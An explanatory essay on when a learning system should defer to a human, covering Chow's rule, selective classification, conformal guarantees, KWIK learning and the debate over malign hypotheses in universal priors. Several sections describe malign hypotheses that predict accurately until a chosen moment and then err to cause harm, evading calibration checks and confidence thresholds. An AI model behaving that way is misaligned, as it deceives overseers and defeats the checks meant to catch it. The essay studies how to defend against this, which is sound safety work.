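# When a cautious learner should ask for help: abstention thresholds and malign hypotheses

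## Learners that can ask for help, and hypotheses that behave well until it matters

In machine learning, a learner that can defer is a program that, in each round, either makes a decision itself or leaves it to a person. For example, a spam filter may leave a doubtful message to its owner, and a program that answers email for a sales representative may pass an awkward client back to the representative. Answering takes the person's time, but each answer gives the learner a new example of the right decision. The learner needs a deferral rule, a test it applies in every round to determine whether to decide or defer. The rule usually includes a threshold, a number that the designer sets. At one extreme of the threshold, the learner interrupts the person constantly, and at the other it makes mistakes that the person would have prevented.

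If the learner's mistakes are roughly random, setting the threshold mostly means balancing those two downsides. It becomes much harder if some of the models inside the learner are accurate except when a mistake would do damage.

A learner defers, or abstains, when it declines to predict or act. If a human then supplies the answer, the learner has made a query. The human is a demonstrator if the learner tries to imitate them, and a mentor if the learner pursues a reward and the human steps in to act for it.

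### The learner and its hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses. A hypothesis is a candidate model that assigns probabilities to what will happen next, or to what a human would do next, given everything so far. The hypothesis "this is a fair coin" gives heads a probability of one half whatever the earlier tosses. The hypothesis "this is a deck in a known order" gives the next card a probability of one. Each hypothesis has a prior weight, the probability the learner gives it before seeing any data, and the prior weights add up to at most one. Data turn prior weights into posterior weights by Bayes' rule:

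posterior weight of H = (prior weight of H × probability that H gave to the data) ÷ (the sum of that product over all hypotheses)

The learner can then predict by averaging the predictions of all hypotheses by weight, which gives the Bayes mixture. Or it can use only the hypothesis with the greatest posterior weight, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, point out that much practical machine learning approximates the MAP method, because an engineer trains one neural network with some penalty on complexity and then uses only that network.

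Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, adapted the Bayesian learner to imitation. In each round, either the imitator or the demonstrator picks an action, the environment responds, and the record grows to include who acted, the action and the response. Earlier theory had assumed episodes that restart, as when a driving program gets a new car after each crash, but Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for a setting that never resets. Their imitator updates its weights only on rounds in which the demonstrator acted, because its own actions are not evidence about what the demonstrator would have done.

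All of this assumes realizability, which means that the learner's hypotheses include the true one, the one that describes the real source of the data. The true hypothesis has prior weight w. Cohen and colleagues need this assumption only for the demonstrator and assume nothing about the surroundings. The assumption is much harder to justify for a learner that models the whole world. Kosoy (2023) argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a machine can only work with hypotheses it can feasibly compute, and that these are unlikely to include a true description of the real world.

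The obvious remedy is to consider a great many hypotheses. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, includes all programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, which is a formal version of Occam's razor. No computer can evaluate it exactly, though Cohen and colleagues mention a computable variant that admits only programs whose running time grows linearly. However, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, recommend the smallest class that contains the truth, because the total weight is fixed and every needless hypothesis leaves less for the others. Universal induction has no grounds for excluding any hypothesis, so it cannot follow that advice.

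How much harm a small w does depends on the method of prediction. When the data are deterministic, the mixture gives the true sequence a probability of at least w, however long the sequence grows, because the true hypothesis alone contributes that much. The probabilities the mixture puts on wrong predictions therefore sum to at most ln(1/w) over all rounds, which is about 28 for w = 2⁻⁴⁰.

The corresponding limit for MAP prediction is on the order of 1/w, about 10¹² for the same w. Poland and Hutter show with a small example that the error can be that large. The true sequence is all ones. There are N hypotheses of equal weight, one of them true, and each false one switches from predicting ones to predicting zeros at a different round. In each of the first N − 1 rounds, one false hypothesis is about to fail, and it has the same weight as the true one. A predictor that compares only the best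 explanation for "one" with the best explanation for "zero" is therefore evenly split in each of those rounds. The mixture's total error is only roughly ln N, because it also counts all the hypotheses that have yet to fail, which still predict "one".

### One error, at the wrong time

A malign hypothesis predicts correctly until a chosen moment and then errs in order to cause harm. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) uses the term for any hypothesis with catastrophic output, regardless of its internal mechanism. The arithmetic below doesn't depend on the mechanism either.

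Suppose the true hypothesis has prior weight 2⁻⁴⁰ and a malign one has 2⁻³⁰. Under the universal prior, this means the malign program is ten bits shorter. The prior odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the malign hypothesis. The two make identical predictions for 1,000 rounds and first differ in round 1,001, the round that does the damage. Evidence shifts weight between two hypotheses only where their predictions differ, so in each of the first 1,000 rounds Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. The odds are still 1,024 to 1 after round 1,000, and they would be the same after a million rounds of agreement.

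A learner with an error limit of 28 can still fail this way because the limit applies only to the total error and doesn't restrict when errors occur. Suppose that both hypotheses are deterministic and that the first 1,000 rounds have eliminated every other one. Measured in bits of surprise (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened), the mixture's limit is 40 over all rounds. It has used about 30 of them eliminating the other hypotheses. In round 1,001 it gives the truth a probability of 1 in 1,025, which uses the remaining 10. The harm therefore occurs without violating the theorem.

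Cohen and colleagues' imitator is worse off in one respect, because its weights change only when the demonstrator acts. If the imitator acts on the malign prediction in round 1,001, the weights stay the same and the odds are still 1,024 to 1 in round 1,002. A single query in round 1,001 would have reduced the malign hypothesis's weight to zero, because the demonstrator would have done what the true hypothesis predicted.

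The argument for expecting such hypotheses, which Xu (2020) sets out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The universal prior gives more weight to shorter programs, regardless of how long they take to run. A very short program can describe an entire simple universe, such as Conway's Game of Life, and agents might evolve there who realise that their behaviour affects predictions made elsewhere. They would have a motive to predict accurately for a long time and then falsify a prediction that matters. One objection is that "predict well, then switch" must take more code than "predict well". Xu replies that the program does not need code for the switch, because the switch follows from the agents' aims. Opinion on the argument remains divided. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, abandoned an earlier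 view that the argument was simply wrong, but still guessed that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

Suppose an inaccurate but not malign hypothesis errs in one of 1,001 rounds, chosen at random, and only one round is dangerous. The chance that the error falls in the dangerous round is about 0.1 per cent. A malign hypothesis with the same accuracy errs in that round with certainty. This is why, as Demski argues, a prior can be close to ideal for prediction and still be unfit for making decisions. A few errors that would be tolerable if they occurred at random may be catastrophic if an adversary determines when they occur. Most inaccurate hypotheses also err early and often, so data rule them out long before anything depends on them.

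### The dilemma

The simplest policy is to follow the hypothesis with the higher posterior weight (MAP). In the example, this works 1,000 times and then causes harm. Using the mixture instead does not help, because it gives the malign prediction a probability of 1,024/1,025.

The opposite policy is to defer whenever any surviving hypothesis with a prior weight of at least 2⁻⁴⁰ disagrees with the rest. The true hypothesis has enough weight to count, so the learner never acts against it. Demski notes that under this sort of rule, malign hypotheses can only agree with the true one or block the output. But they can block it very often. Prior weights sum to at most one, so as many as 2⁴⁰ hypotheses, or about 10¹², could have a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰. If they are deterministic, each query eliminates at least one of them, but it may eliminate only one. If each errs in a different round, with no other hypothesis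 erring in that round, the learner defers about 10¹² times. Answering those queries at one per second would take about 35,000 years.

The example is also generous. When Cohen presented the imitation work in a post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Christiano replied that the correct model of a human demonstrator probably has a prior weight below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴. He also gave a case meant to show that even a cleverer rule can't avoid the queries if it looks only at the predictions. There are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, all N − 1 bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the others, all hypotheses but one recommend the right action, and the remaining bad hypothesis predicts that this action would be catastrophic. The learner therefore always sees one hypothesis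 disagreeing with all the rest. The lone hypothesis is right only once, but the learner can't tell when, so it must query every time, and the number of queries grows as 1/w.

Cohen noted that the picture is not perfectly symmetrical, since some bad hypotheses drop out along the way. He accepted the conclusion but disputed that the case predicts what would happen in practice. Ordinary wrong hypotheses fail many at a time. If the next observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the true one will probably have predicted some other text, and that observation removes them all. As long as this continues, the number of halvings needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, and about forty would be enough in the example. Christiano replied that this cannot continue if there are any malign hypotheses, because competent ones err very rarely. The relevant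 quantity is then the malign-to-true ratio, which is m, the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses, divided by w.

The same exchange explained why that ratio translates into queries. Cohen observed that a single malign hypothesis 1,024 times as heavy as the truth takes one query to stop. But a program ten bits shorter than the true one has room for ten more bits, which Christiano noted can be filled with anything. They can specify any of 1,024 different rounds in which to err, so the shorter program has up to 1,024 variants, each as heavy as the truth and each needing its own query. With an advantage of a hundred bits, which Christiano did not think surprising for models a trillion bits long, there would be about 2¹⁰⁰ variants.

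To choose 2⁻⁴⁰ as a cut-off, the designer has to know that the true hypothesis weighs at least that much, which requires a lower bound δ on w. If the cut-off is too high, the rule excludes the true hypothesis along with the nuisances, and the malign hypotheses above the cut-off can agree on a harmful action without dissent. A lower cut-off reduces this risk but admits more hypotheses that can cause a halt.

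### What a rule can test

A deferral rule needs some quantity to compare with its threshold, and the candidates are confidence, disagreement and possible harm.

Confidence is the probability that the learner gives to its favoured prediction. In round 1,001 it is 99.9 per cent, so a learner that defers only below 99 per cent accepts the malign prediction. The designer could raise the threshold above 1,024/1,025, but the learner would then halt whenever hypotheses with a combined posterior weight of 0.1 per cent make a different prediction, whatever the prediction is about.

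A test for disagreement does make the learner ask for help in round 1,001, because the true hypothesis predicts something different from the majority. The test ignores how much weight the majority has and checks only whether all the hypotheses the designer includes agree. The number of requests for help depends on which hypotheses those are and how many of them can disagree with the rest one at a time.

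A learner could decide whether to ask based on possible harm, going ahead when its hypotheses differ over something trivial and querying only when an action might be irreversible. Kosoy calls irreversible transitions traps and gives jumping off a cliff as an example. Where dangerous rounds are rare, this could avoid most queries. But if the learner estimates danger from the hypotheses themselves, the malign ones contribute to the estimate. In Christiano's case, each lone dissenter predicts a catastrophe from the correct action, so a test for harm would halt the learner every time.

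## Deferring when confidence is low

Most learners that can defer do so when their confidence is too low. Researchers call this selective prediction, or selective classification when the answer is one of a fixed set of labels. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest on the subject.

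A selective classifier has two parts. One chooses an answer for every case, and the other scores that answer. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the learner gives the answer; otherwise it defers. The simplest score is the probability the learner assigns to the answer.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a recognition system that knows the relevant probabilities. Suppose that deferring costs c, a wrong answer costs L and a right answer costs nothing. If the favoured answer has a chance p of being wrong, giving it costs pL on average, while deferring costs c for certain. Answering is cheaper when pL is less than c, so the learner should

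predict only if p < c/L.

If the owner of a spam filter needs one minute to check a message and 50 minutes to recover from losing an important one, c/L is 2 per cent. The filter should then decide by itself only when it is more than 98 per cent confident. At exactly 98 per cent, deciding and deferring take the same expected time, so either choice will do. With only two possible labels, the favoured one is never more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong, so a learner should never defer when c/L is above 50 per cent.

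To apply the rule, the learner only needs to know which side of the threshold a label's probability falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2 and L = 1, where a learner that knows a label is more than 80 per cent likely does not need to know whether the figure is 88 or 96 per cent.

Designers often can't assign a numerical loss to an error. They can instead cap the error rate among the answers given and have the learner answer as many cases as the cap allows, or fix the share of cases it must answer and minimise the errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the optimal strategy for all three versions of the problem, again for a known distribution. A real learner has to estimate p, and what follows depends on the source of that estimate.

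### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the learner answers. Selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A filter that decides 800 of 1,000 messages and gets 16 of them wrong has a coverage of 80 per cent and a selective risk of 2 per cent. Lowering τ increases coverage and usually increases selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every τ gives the risk-coverage curve.

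The best possible curve depends on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. If a classifier would be right in 90 per cent of cases when answering everything, perfect scores would let it answer that 90 per cent without an error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attribute the shortfall of real classifiers to noise in the data, limits of the model, ranking errors, small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data after training. Engineers often try to improve the scores by rescaling them, so that an overconfident 99 becomes a more accurate 90. Rabanser and Papernot found that this does little to close the gap, because it barely changes the ranking.

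El-Yaniv and Wiener study what can be guaranteed about a learner after it has seen a finite number of examples. They assume that all cases come independently from one fixed distribution and that one of the learner's hypotheses is always correct. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, a learner that answers every case has an error rate of at most about 0.12 per cent, with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The guaranteed error rate falls as the learner answers fewer cases, and it reaches zero if the learner answers only where all the hypotheses that fit the examples agree.

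Later work relaxed the assumption of a perfect hypothesis. In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), Wiener and El-Yaniv showed that, under certain conditions, a learner that may abstain in some region of cases can match its best available hypothesis on the rest, and that this region shrinks as examples accumulate. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv used labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps a trained network's selective risk below a target. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network answered almost 60 per cent of cases, and they could guarantee with 99.9 per cent probability that its top five guesses included the correct label in at least 98 per cent of those.

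### Calibration and conformal methods

Chow's rule works as intended if the learner's probabilities are calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistician A. P. Dawid's definition, under which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast, and likewise for every other figure. Because calibration is a property of averages, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning in a place where it rains on 30 per cent of days is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

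Conformal methods do not require calibrated scores. They set the threshold using held-out cases, meaning cases with known answers that the learner did not train on. For each possible threshold, the designer counts the held-out cases that the learner would answer wrongly. If there are n held-out cases and k such errors, the designer picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the permitted error rate.

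With 999 held-out cases and a permitted rate of 1 per cent, the threshold may let through at most nine errors. The chance that the learner answers the next case and gets it wrong is then at most 1 per cent. This follows from symmetry alone. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, any of the 1,000 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Even if the new case is an error, at most ten of the 1,000 are errors at that threshold, so the chance that the new case is one of them is at most 1 per cent. Poor confidence scores don't break this guarantee, but they make the learner defer more often.

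The guarantee covers the share of all cases that the learner answers wrongly. The error rate among the answered cases is harder to control because the threshold changes both the number of wrong answers and the total number of answers. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) attempts to certify that rate, along with other quantities, from a finite sample.

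These guarantees all concern average error rates on cases like those already seen. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, a learner can stay within a 1 per cent limit while getting every dangerous case wrong. The problem is worse in the earlier example of a malign hypothesis that is accurate for 1,000 rounds. If the designer uses those rounds as held-out cases, there are no errors, so the method certifies an error rate of 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, for the next round. But the malign hypothesis is certain to err in that round. The guarantee does not cover that round because it requires the rounds to be interchangeable, and they are not when the timing of the error is not random.

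A calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem even afterwards, because the learner has given 1,001 answers with at least 99.9 per cent confidence, and 99.9 per cent of them were right.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* that classical selective classification assumes a single distribution of test cases. They instead let an adversary insert cases.

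### Stated thresholds for language models

Language models give plausible false answers to questions they could decline. Kalai and colleagues blame this partly on grading. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

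This is Chow's rule written into the question. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses one point and a wrong answer loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points, so c/L is 1 − t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is three points, and the model should answer only when its chance of error is below 25 per cent.

Penalising errors can reverse a comparison between models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini scores minus 51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores minus 4.

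In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with the stakes stated in each prompt. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. In a second test, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With a penalty of one point, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55.

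A model may have its own abstention threshold even when it isn't given one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, abstains when its confidence falls below about 39 per cent. That threshold would be right under Chow's rule if a wrong answer were only about 1.6 times as bad as an abstention. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tries to make the threshold adjustable by training models on prompts that specify the reward for abstaining.

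In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions with problems such as false premises and missing information, and found that training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that a single confidence threshold is unsuitable for such questions, because judging whether an answer is likely to be correct requires a different signal from judging whether the question should be answered at all.

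### A malign majority

Testing can reveal the failures of language models described above, but it may miss a failure caused by malign hypotheses. Suppose such hypotheses hold 99 per cent of a learner's posterior weight and the true hypothesis holds the other 1 per cent. All of them are deterministic and have agreed in every round so far. In the next round, the malign hypotheses all give the same harmful answer, and the true hypothesis gives a different one. The learner is then 99 per cent confident in the harmful answer, although it is certainly wrong. This exceeds the 98 per cent that Chow's rule requires for the spam filter, so under the same threshold the learner gives that answer without asking for help.

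To see what threshold would have prevented this, let v be the posterior weight of the true hypothesis, and suppose every other hypothesis gives the harmful answer. The learner's confidence in that answer is then 1 − v. The learner defers only if this confidence is below τ, so τ must exceed 1 − v.

Now suppose the majority is right and wrong hypotheses with a combined weight of v disagree. The learner's confidence is again 1 − v, so it defers again. The rule uses only this confidence, so it must give the same result in both rounds. A threshold high enough for the true hypothesis to force deferral on its own therefore also lets any equally heavy group of wrong hypotheses force deferral.

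More data of the same kind will not increase v, because the odds stay at the malign-to-true ratio, m/w, until the malign hypotheses err. Once the data have eliminated everything else, v is w/(w + m), or 1/(1 + m/w). That is also the learner's estimate of its chance of error, and Chow's rule has it defer only if the estimate is at least c/L. For the rule to prevent the harm, then, the costs must satisfy

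L/c ≥ 1 + m/w.

The threshold depends directly on how corrupted the prior is, but not on the number of rounds or the actual size of the harm. With the ten-bit advantage of the earlier example, an error must count as at least 1,025 times as bad as a query. With the hundred-bit advantage that Christiano did not find surprising, the factor is about 10³⁰. If a query takes one minute, the designer would have to treat an error as worse than losing all the minutes humans have ever lived.

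A high threshold also costs queries, though for deterministic hypotheses there is a limit. When the learner defers, no answer has as much as τ of the surviving weight, and that includes the right one. The person's reply therefore eliminates more than 1 − τ of the weight. After n queries less than τⁿ of the original weight is left, but the true hypothesis, with weight w, always survives. So n must be less than ln(1/w) ÷ ln(1/τ). For w = 2⁻⁴⁰, the figures are:

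| Malign-to-true ratio | Confidence required | L as a multiple of c | Limit on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | above 99% | 100 | about 2,760 |
| 1,024 | above 99.902% | 1,025 | about 28,400 |
| 1,048,576 (a 20-bit advantage) | above 99.9999% | 1,048,577 | about 29 million |

These are upper limits. The learner will make far fewer queries when many wrong hypotheses fail at once, as Cohen expects ordinary ones to do.

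A confidence threshold works much better against malign hypotheses when they err in different rounds than when they err together. Suppose there are 1,024 of them, each with the same weight as the true hypothesis and each erring in a different round, and the learner sees the right answer after every round. In the first of these rounds, 1,024 of the 1,025 hypotheses give the right answer. A learner that requires 99 per cent confidence accepts that answer, then discards the hypothesis that erred. It starts to defer only when fewer than 100 hypotheses are left, so it defers 98 times and never gives a wrong answer. A learner that deferred at every disagreement would defer 1,024 times. But if all 1,024 malign hypotheses err in the same round, the learner with the 99 per cent threshold accepts the harmful answer, as in the earlier example.

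A learner that watched for a fall in confidence instead could still miss the harmful answer. In the example with 1,000 rounds of agreement, confidence drops from 100 to 99.9 per cent when that answer appears. But a learner dealing with real messages or real clients is often only 95 or 98 per cent sure of something harmless, so it would rank an answer at 99.9 per cent among its safest. This is a ranking error in Rabanser and Papernot's sense, and a bad one, because a learner that lowers its coverage to be more careful will give up harmless answers long before it gives up this one.

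### Raising the price of an error

Increasing L to reflect a possible catastrophe may not make the learner ask for help, because the learner multiplies L by a chance of error taken from its posterior, which malign hypotheses can dominate. In the example with a 99 per cent malign majority, L was 50 and the query cost c was 1. The learner estimated the loss from answering at 1 per cent of 50, or 0.5, which is less than c, but the actual loss was 50. Doubling L raises the estimate to 1 and the actual loss to 100, so the estimate is still 100 times too low. Unless the harm happens to be large enough already, the designer has to exaggerate it by a factor that depends on the prior.

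*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that even innocent errors in the estimated probabilities stop Chow's rule from giving the best trade-off between errors and deferrals. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer, which did better on remote-sensing images. But a designer who fits such thresholds to past examples learns nothing about malign hypotheses that have been right on all of them. Recalibrating the learner's confidence on past rounds fails for the same reason.

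A very large L eventually makes the learner defer, but it then defers as readily over the wording of a greeting as over a bank transfer. The designer could reduce queries by using the large value only for a fixed list of dangerous actions. However, L/c would still have to reach 1 + m/w for those actions, and any dangerous action missing from the list would get the ordinary threshold. If the learner estimates L instead, the malign hypotheses can predict both that the harmful answer is right and that little would be lost if it were wrong.

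## Deferring until no surviving hypothesis disagrees

A learner with a confidence threshold accepts a harmful answer if the malign hypotheses that predict it have enough total weight. A learner can avoid this by answering only when all the hypotheses that fit the data so far give the same answer, regardless of their weights, and deferring otherwise.

### Learning without mistakes

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) described KWIK learning, in which the learner may say "I don't know" but may not be wrong. The learner and its environment both know the set of hypotheses, H, and the environment secretly picks one of them as the truth. In each round, the environment presents a case, and the learner either answers or says "I don't know". A single answer outside an agreed tolerance fails the whole run, and the designer sets how probable a failed run may be. When the learner says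 "I don't know", it sees the right answer or a noisy observation of it. It may say this only a limited number of times, and the limit should ideally grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

A KWIK guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the true hypothesis and the cases. It therefore covers a hypothesis that is accurate for 1,000 rounds and then fails, whereas the guarantees for selective prediction need future cases to resemble past ones.

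Li and colleagues had in mind agents whose own choices determine what they see. In their example, an agent repeatedly crosses a network by one of three paths. Each stretch of path has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent does not know the weights. After taking the middle path, which costs 13, the agent can explain everything it has seen by giving each feature a weight of one. With those weights, it calculates that the top path costs 14, when the true cost is 12. The agent therefore stays on the middle path forever and never sees the evidence that would correct its weights.

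A KWIK learner instead works out which costs follow from the data. If the features of a new stretch are a linear combination of those it has already seen, it can calculate the cost. Otherwise it has to find out the cost. With three features, this can happen at most three times, even though infinitely many sets of weights are possible.

### The enumeration algorithm

The simplest KWIK learner for a finite H is the enumeration algorithm. It keeps a version space, the set of hypotheses that no observation has contradicted, which starts as all of H. For each new case, the algorithm computes the prediction of every member of the version space. If they all agree, it outputs that prediction. If not, it outputs "I don't know", receives the right answer and deletes every member that predicted something else.

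If H includes the true hypothesis and the answers contain no noise, the algorithm never errs and defers at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in H. The true hypothesis always predicts the right answer, so the algorithm never deletes it, and any unanimous answer is therefore correct. When the algorithm defers, at least two surviving hypotheses disagree, so at least one is wrong, and the algorithm deletes it after receiving the answer. Only |H| − 1 hypotheses are false, so the algorithm can defer at most that many times.

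Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who they are and wants to predict whether tonight's group will fight. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups, so an owner who memorised the outcome for each group could have to defer a million times. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the enumeration algorithm defers at most 379 times, and usually far fewer. If ten of the 20 patrons turn up and a fight breaks out, the instigator must be among them and the peacemaker must be absent, which leaves 100 of the 380 hypotheses.

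As long as H includes the truth, malign hypotheses can't make this learner give a harmful answer, whether they have 1,024 or 10³⁰ times the weight of the true hypothesis. Weights matter only if the designer uses them to decide which hypotheses to include in H. If H contains every hypothesis with a prior weight of at least δ, it has at most 1/δ members, of which at most m/δ are malign.

However, each malign hypothesis may cause a deferral beyond those the learner needs anyway. If the truth is a weighted sum of 1,000 features, a learner that considers only such sums defers at most 1,000 times. Suppose it also considers a million malign hypotheses, each of which matches the true sum until a different round. Li and colleagues show how to combine several KWIK learners by deferring whenever one is unsure or two disagree. If each malign hypothesis is treated as one of these learners, every disagreement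 eliminates at least one learner, so the limit rises to 1,001,000 deferrals.

### Majority voting

A learner that never defers can follow the majority of its version space. Whenever the majority is wrong, the right answer eliminates at least half of the version space, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. With a million hypotheses, that is at most 19 mistakes, compared with up to 999,999 deferrals for enumeration.

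If a KWIK learner guesses whenever it would have deferred, any limit on its deferrals becomes a limit on its mistakes. But a limit on mistakes does not give an equally low limit on deferrals. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give an example in which exactly one string of binary digits is positive. A learner that answers "negative" until it is wrong makes only one mistake, because that mistake reveals the positive string. A KWIK learner must defer on every new string until the positive one appears, which can mean 1,048,575 deferrals for strings of 20 digits.

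If the positive string stands for a catastrophe, the majority voter's only mistake is the one the designer most needed to prevent.

### Christiano's N decisions

In Christiano's case from *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one hypothesis disagrees with all the rest on every decision. With four hypotheses and four decisions, the predictions could be these:

| Decision | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Hypothesis D |
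|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | go | go | go |
| 2 | go | stop | go | go |
| 3 | go | go | stop | go |
| 4 | go | go | go | stop |

If C is true, the learner must stop on decision 3 and proceed on the others. But the table would look the same if A, B or D were true.

If the learner follows the majority without asking, it causes a catastrophe on decision 2 if B is true and on decision 3 if C is true. Following the lone dissenter is riskier, because the dissenter on decision 1 has only a one in four chance of being right. A learner that must avoid every catastrophe therefore has to query on each decision until it knows which hypothesis is true. Each reply either rules out the dissenter or rules out every other hypothesis. With N hypotheses, this takes up to N − 1 queries, which is the enumeration bound. If every hypothesis is equally likely to be true, the average is about N/2.

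Cohen's remark that the hypotheses are not quite symmetrical refers to these deletions. Once half the hypotheses are gone, the dissenter's chance of being right has risen from 1/N to 2/N. For large N that is still tiny, but the learner still has to ask.

Querying at random saves very little. Until the dissenter turns out to be right, the learner sees the same thing whichever of the remaining hypotheses is true. So to keep the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent in every case, it must query with a probability of at least 99 per cent on each decision where a hypothesis dissents, which comes to about 0.99N queries in the worst case.

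With equal prior weights, w is 1/N, so the number of queries grows as 1/w. Christiano noted that results in this area usually depend on the logarithm of 1/w. The difference comes from how much information each reply provides. Picking out one hypothesis among a million takes about 20 bits, and a question that splits the hypotheses evenly provides one bit, so 20 such questions are enough. When one hypothesis disagrees with 999,999 others, the reply is almost certain in advance and provides about 0.00002 bits on average. Letting the learner choose which decisions to ask about wouldn't help, because every decision splits the hypotheses this way.

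If w is below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴, as Christiano thinks likely for a model of a human, 1/w has at least about 30 trillion digits. He allowed that a rule might do better by using "some other feature of the hypothesis class". Cohen also said that he judges a rule by the long-run share of rounds in which it queries, not by the total. Any finite limit on the total eventually brings that share down to zero, but in Christiano's case it can stay at 100 per cent for the first N − 1 decisions. Cohen and Christiano disagree about whether real malign hypotheses would spread out their errors, which determines how close they would come to this case.

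### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues worked out how many deferrals a learner avoids if it may make a few mistakes. Their learner chooses between two answers and sees the right one after every round. Suppose it has a million hypotheses and may make one mistake. If fewer than 1,000 hypotheses (the square root of a million) in the version space support the minority answer, the learner gives the majority answer. Otherwise it defers. Each deferral before the mistake deletes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so at most 1,000 can occur. A mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, and the learner then switches to enumeration, which adds fewer than 1,000 deferrals. The total is at most 2,000, compared with 999,999 when no mistake is allowed.

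For k permitted mistakes, the same method gives a limit of

(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1)) deferrals.

With k = 2, the learner at first defers only when the minority exceeds 10,000. After one mistake it lowers the cut-off to at most 100, and after a second it requires unanimity. It defers at most 100 times in each stage.

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to go up one floor at a time, but with two, you can drop the first from widely spaced floors until it breaks, then use the second to test the floors you skipped since the last safe drop. The building's floors correspond to the |H| hypotheses, and having k + 1 eggs corresponds to being permitted k mistakes. Using the puzzle's solution, they lower the limit for one mistake to √(2|H|), or about 1,414 for a million hypotheses.

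Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, tightened the result for every k. They count mistakes and deferrals together and show that an optimal learner never needs more than t of them, where t is the largest number for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|.

Here C(t, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from t. Some sets of hypotheses need exactly this many. One example is a set in which each hypothesis says "yes" to numbers up to some cut-off of its own and "no" above it. For a million hypotheses, the limits are:

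| Mistakes permitted | Deferrals, by the formula of Sayedi and colleagues | Deferrals plus mistakes, by the formula of Zhang and Chaudhuri |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 19 | 39 | 19 |

A learner that is allowed 19 mistakes can use majority voting and never defer. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) therefore places the model between KWIK learning, which allows no mistakes, and ordinary online learning, which has no deferrals.

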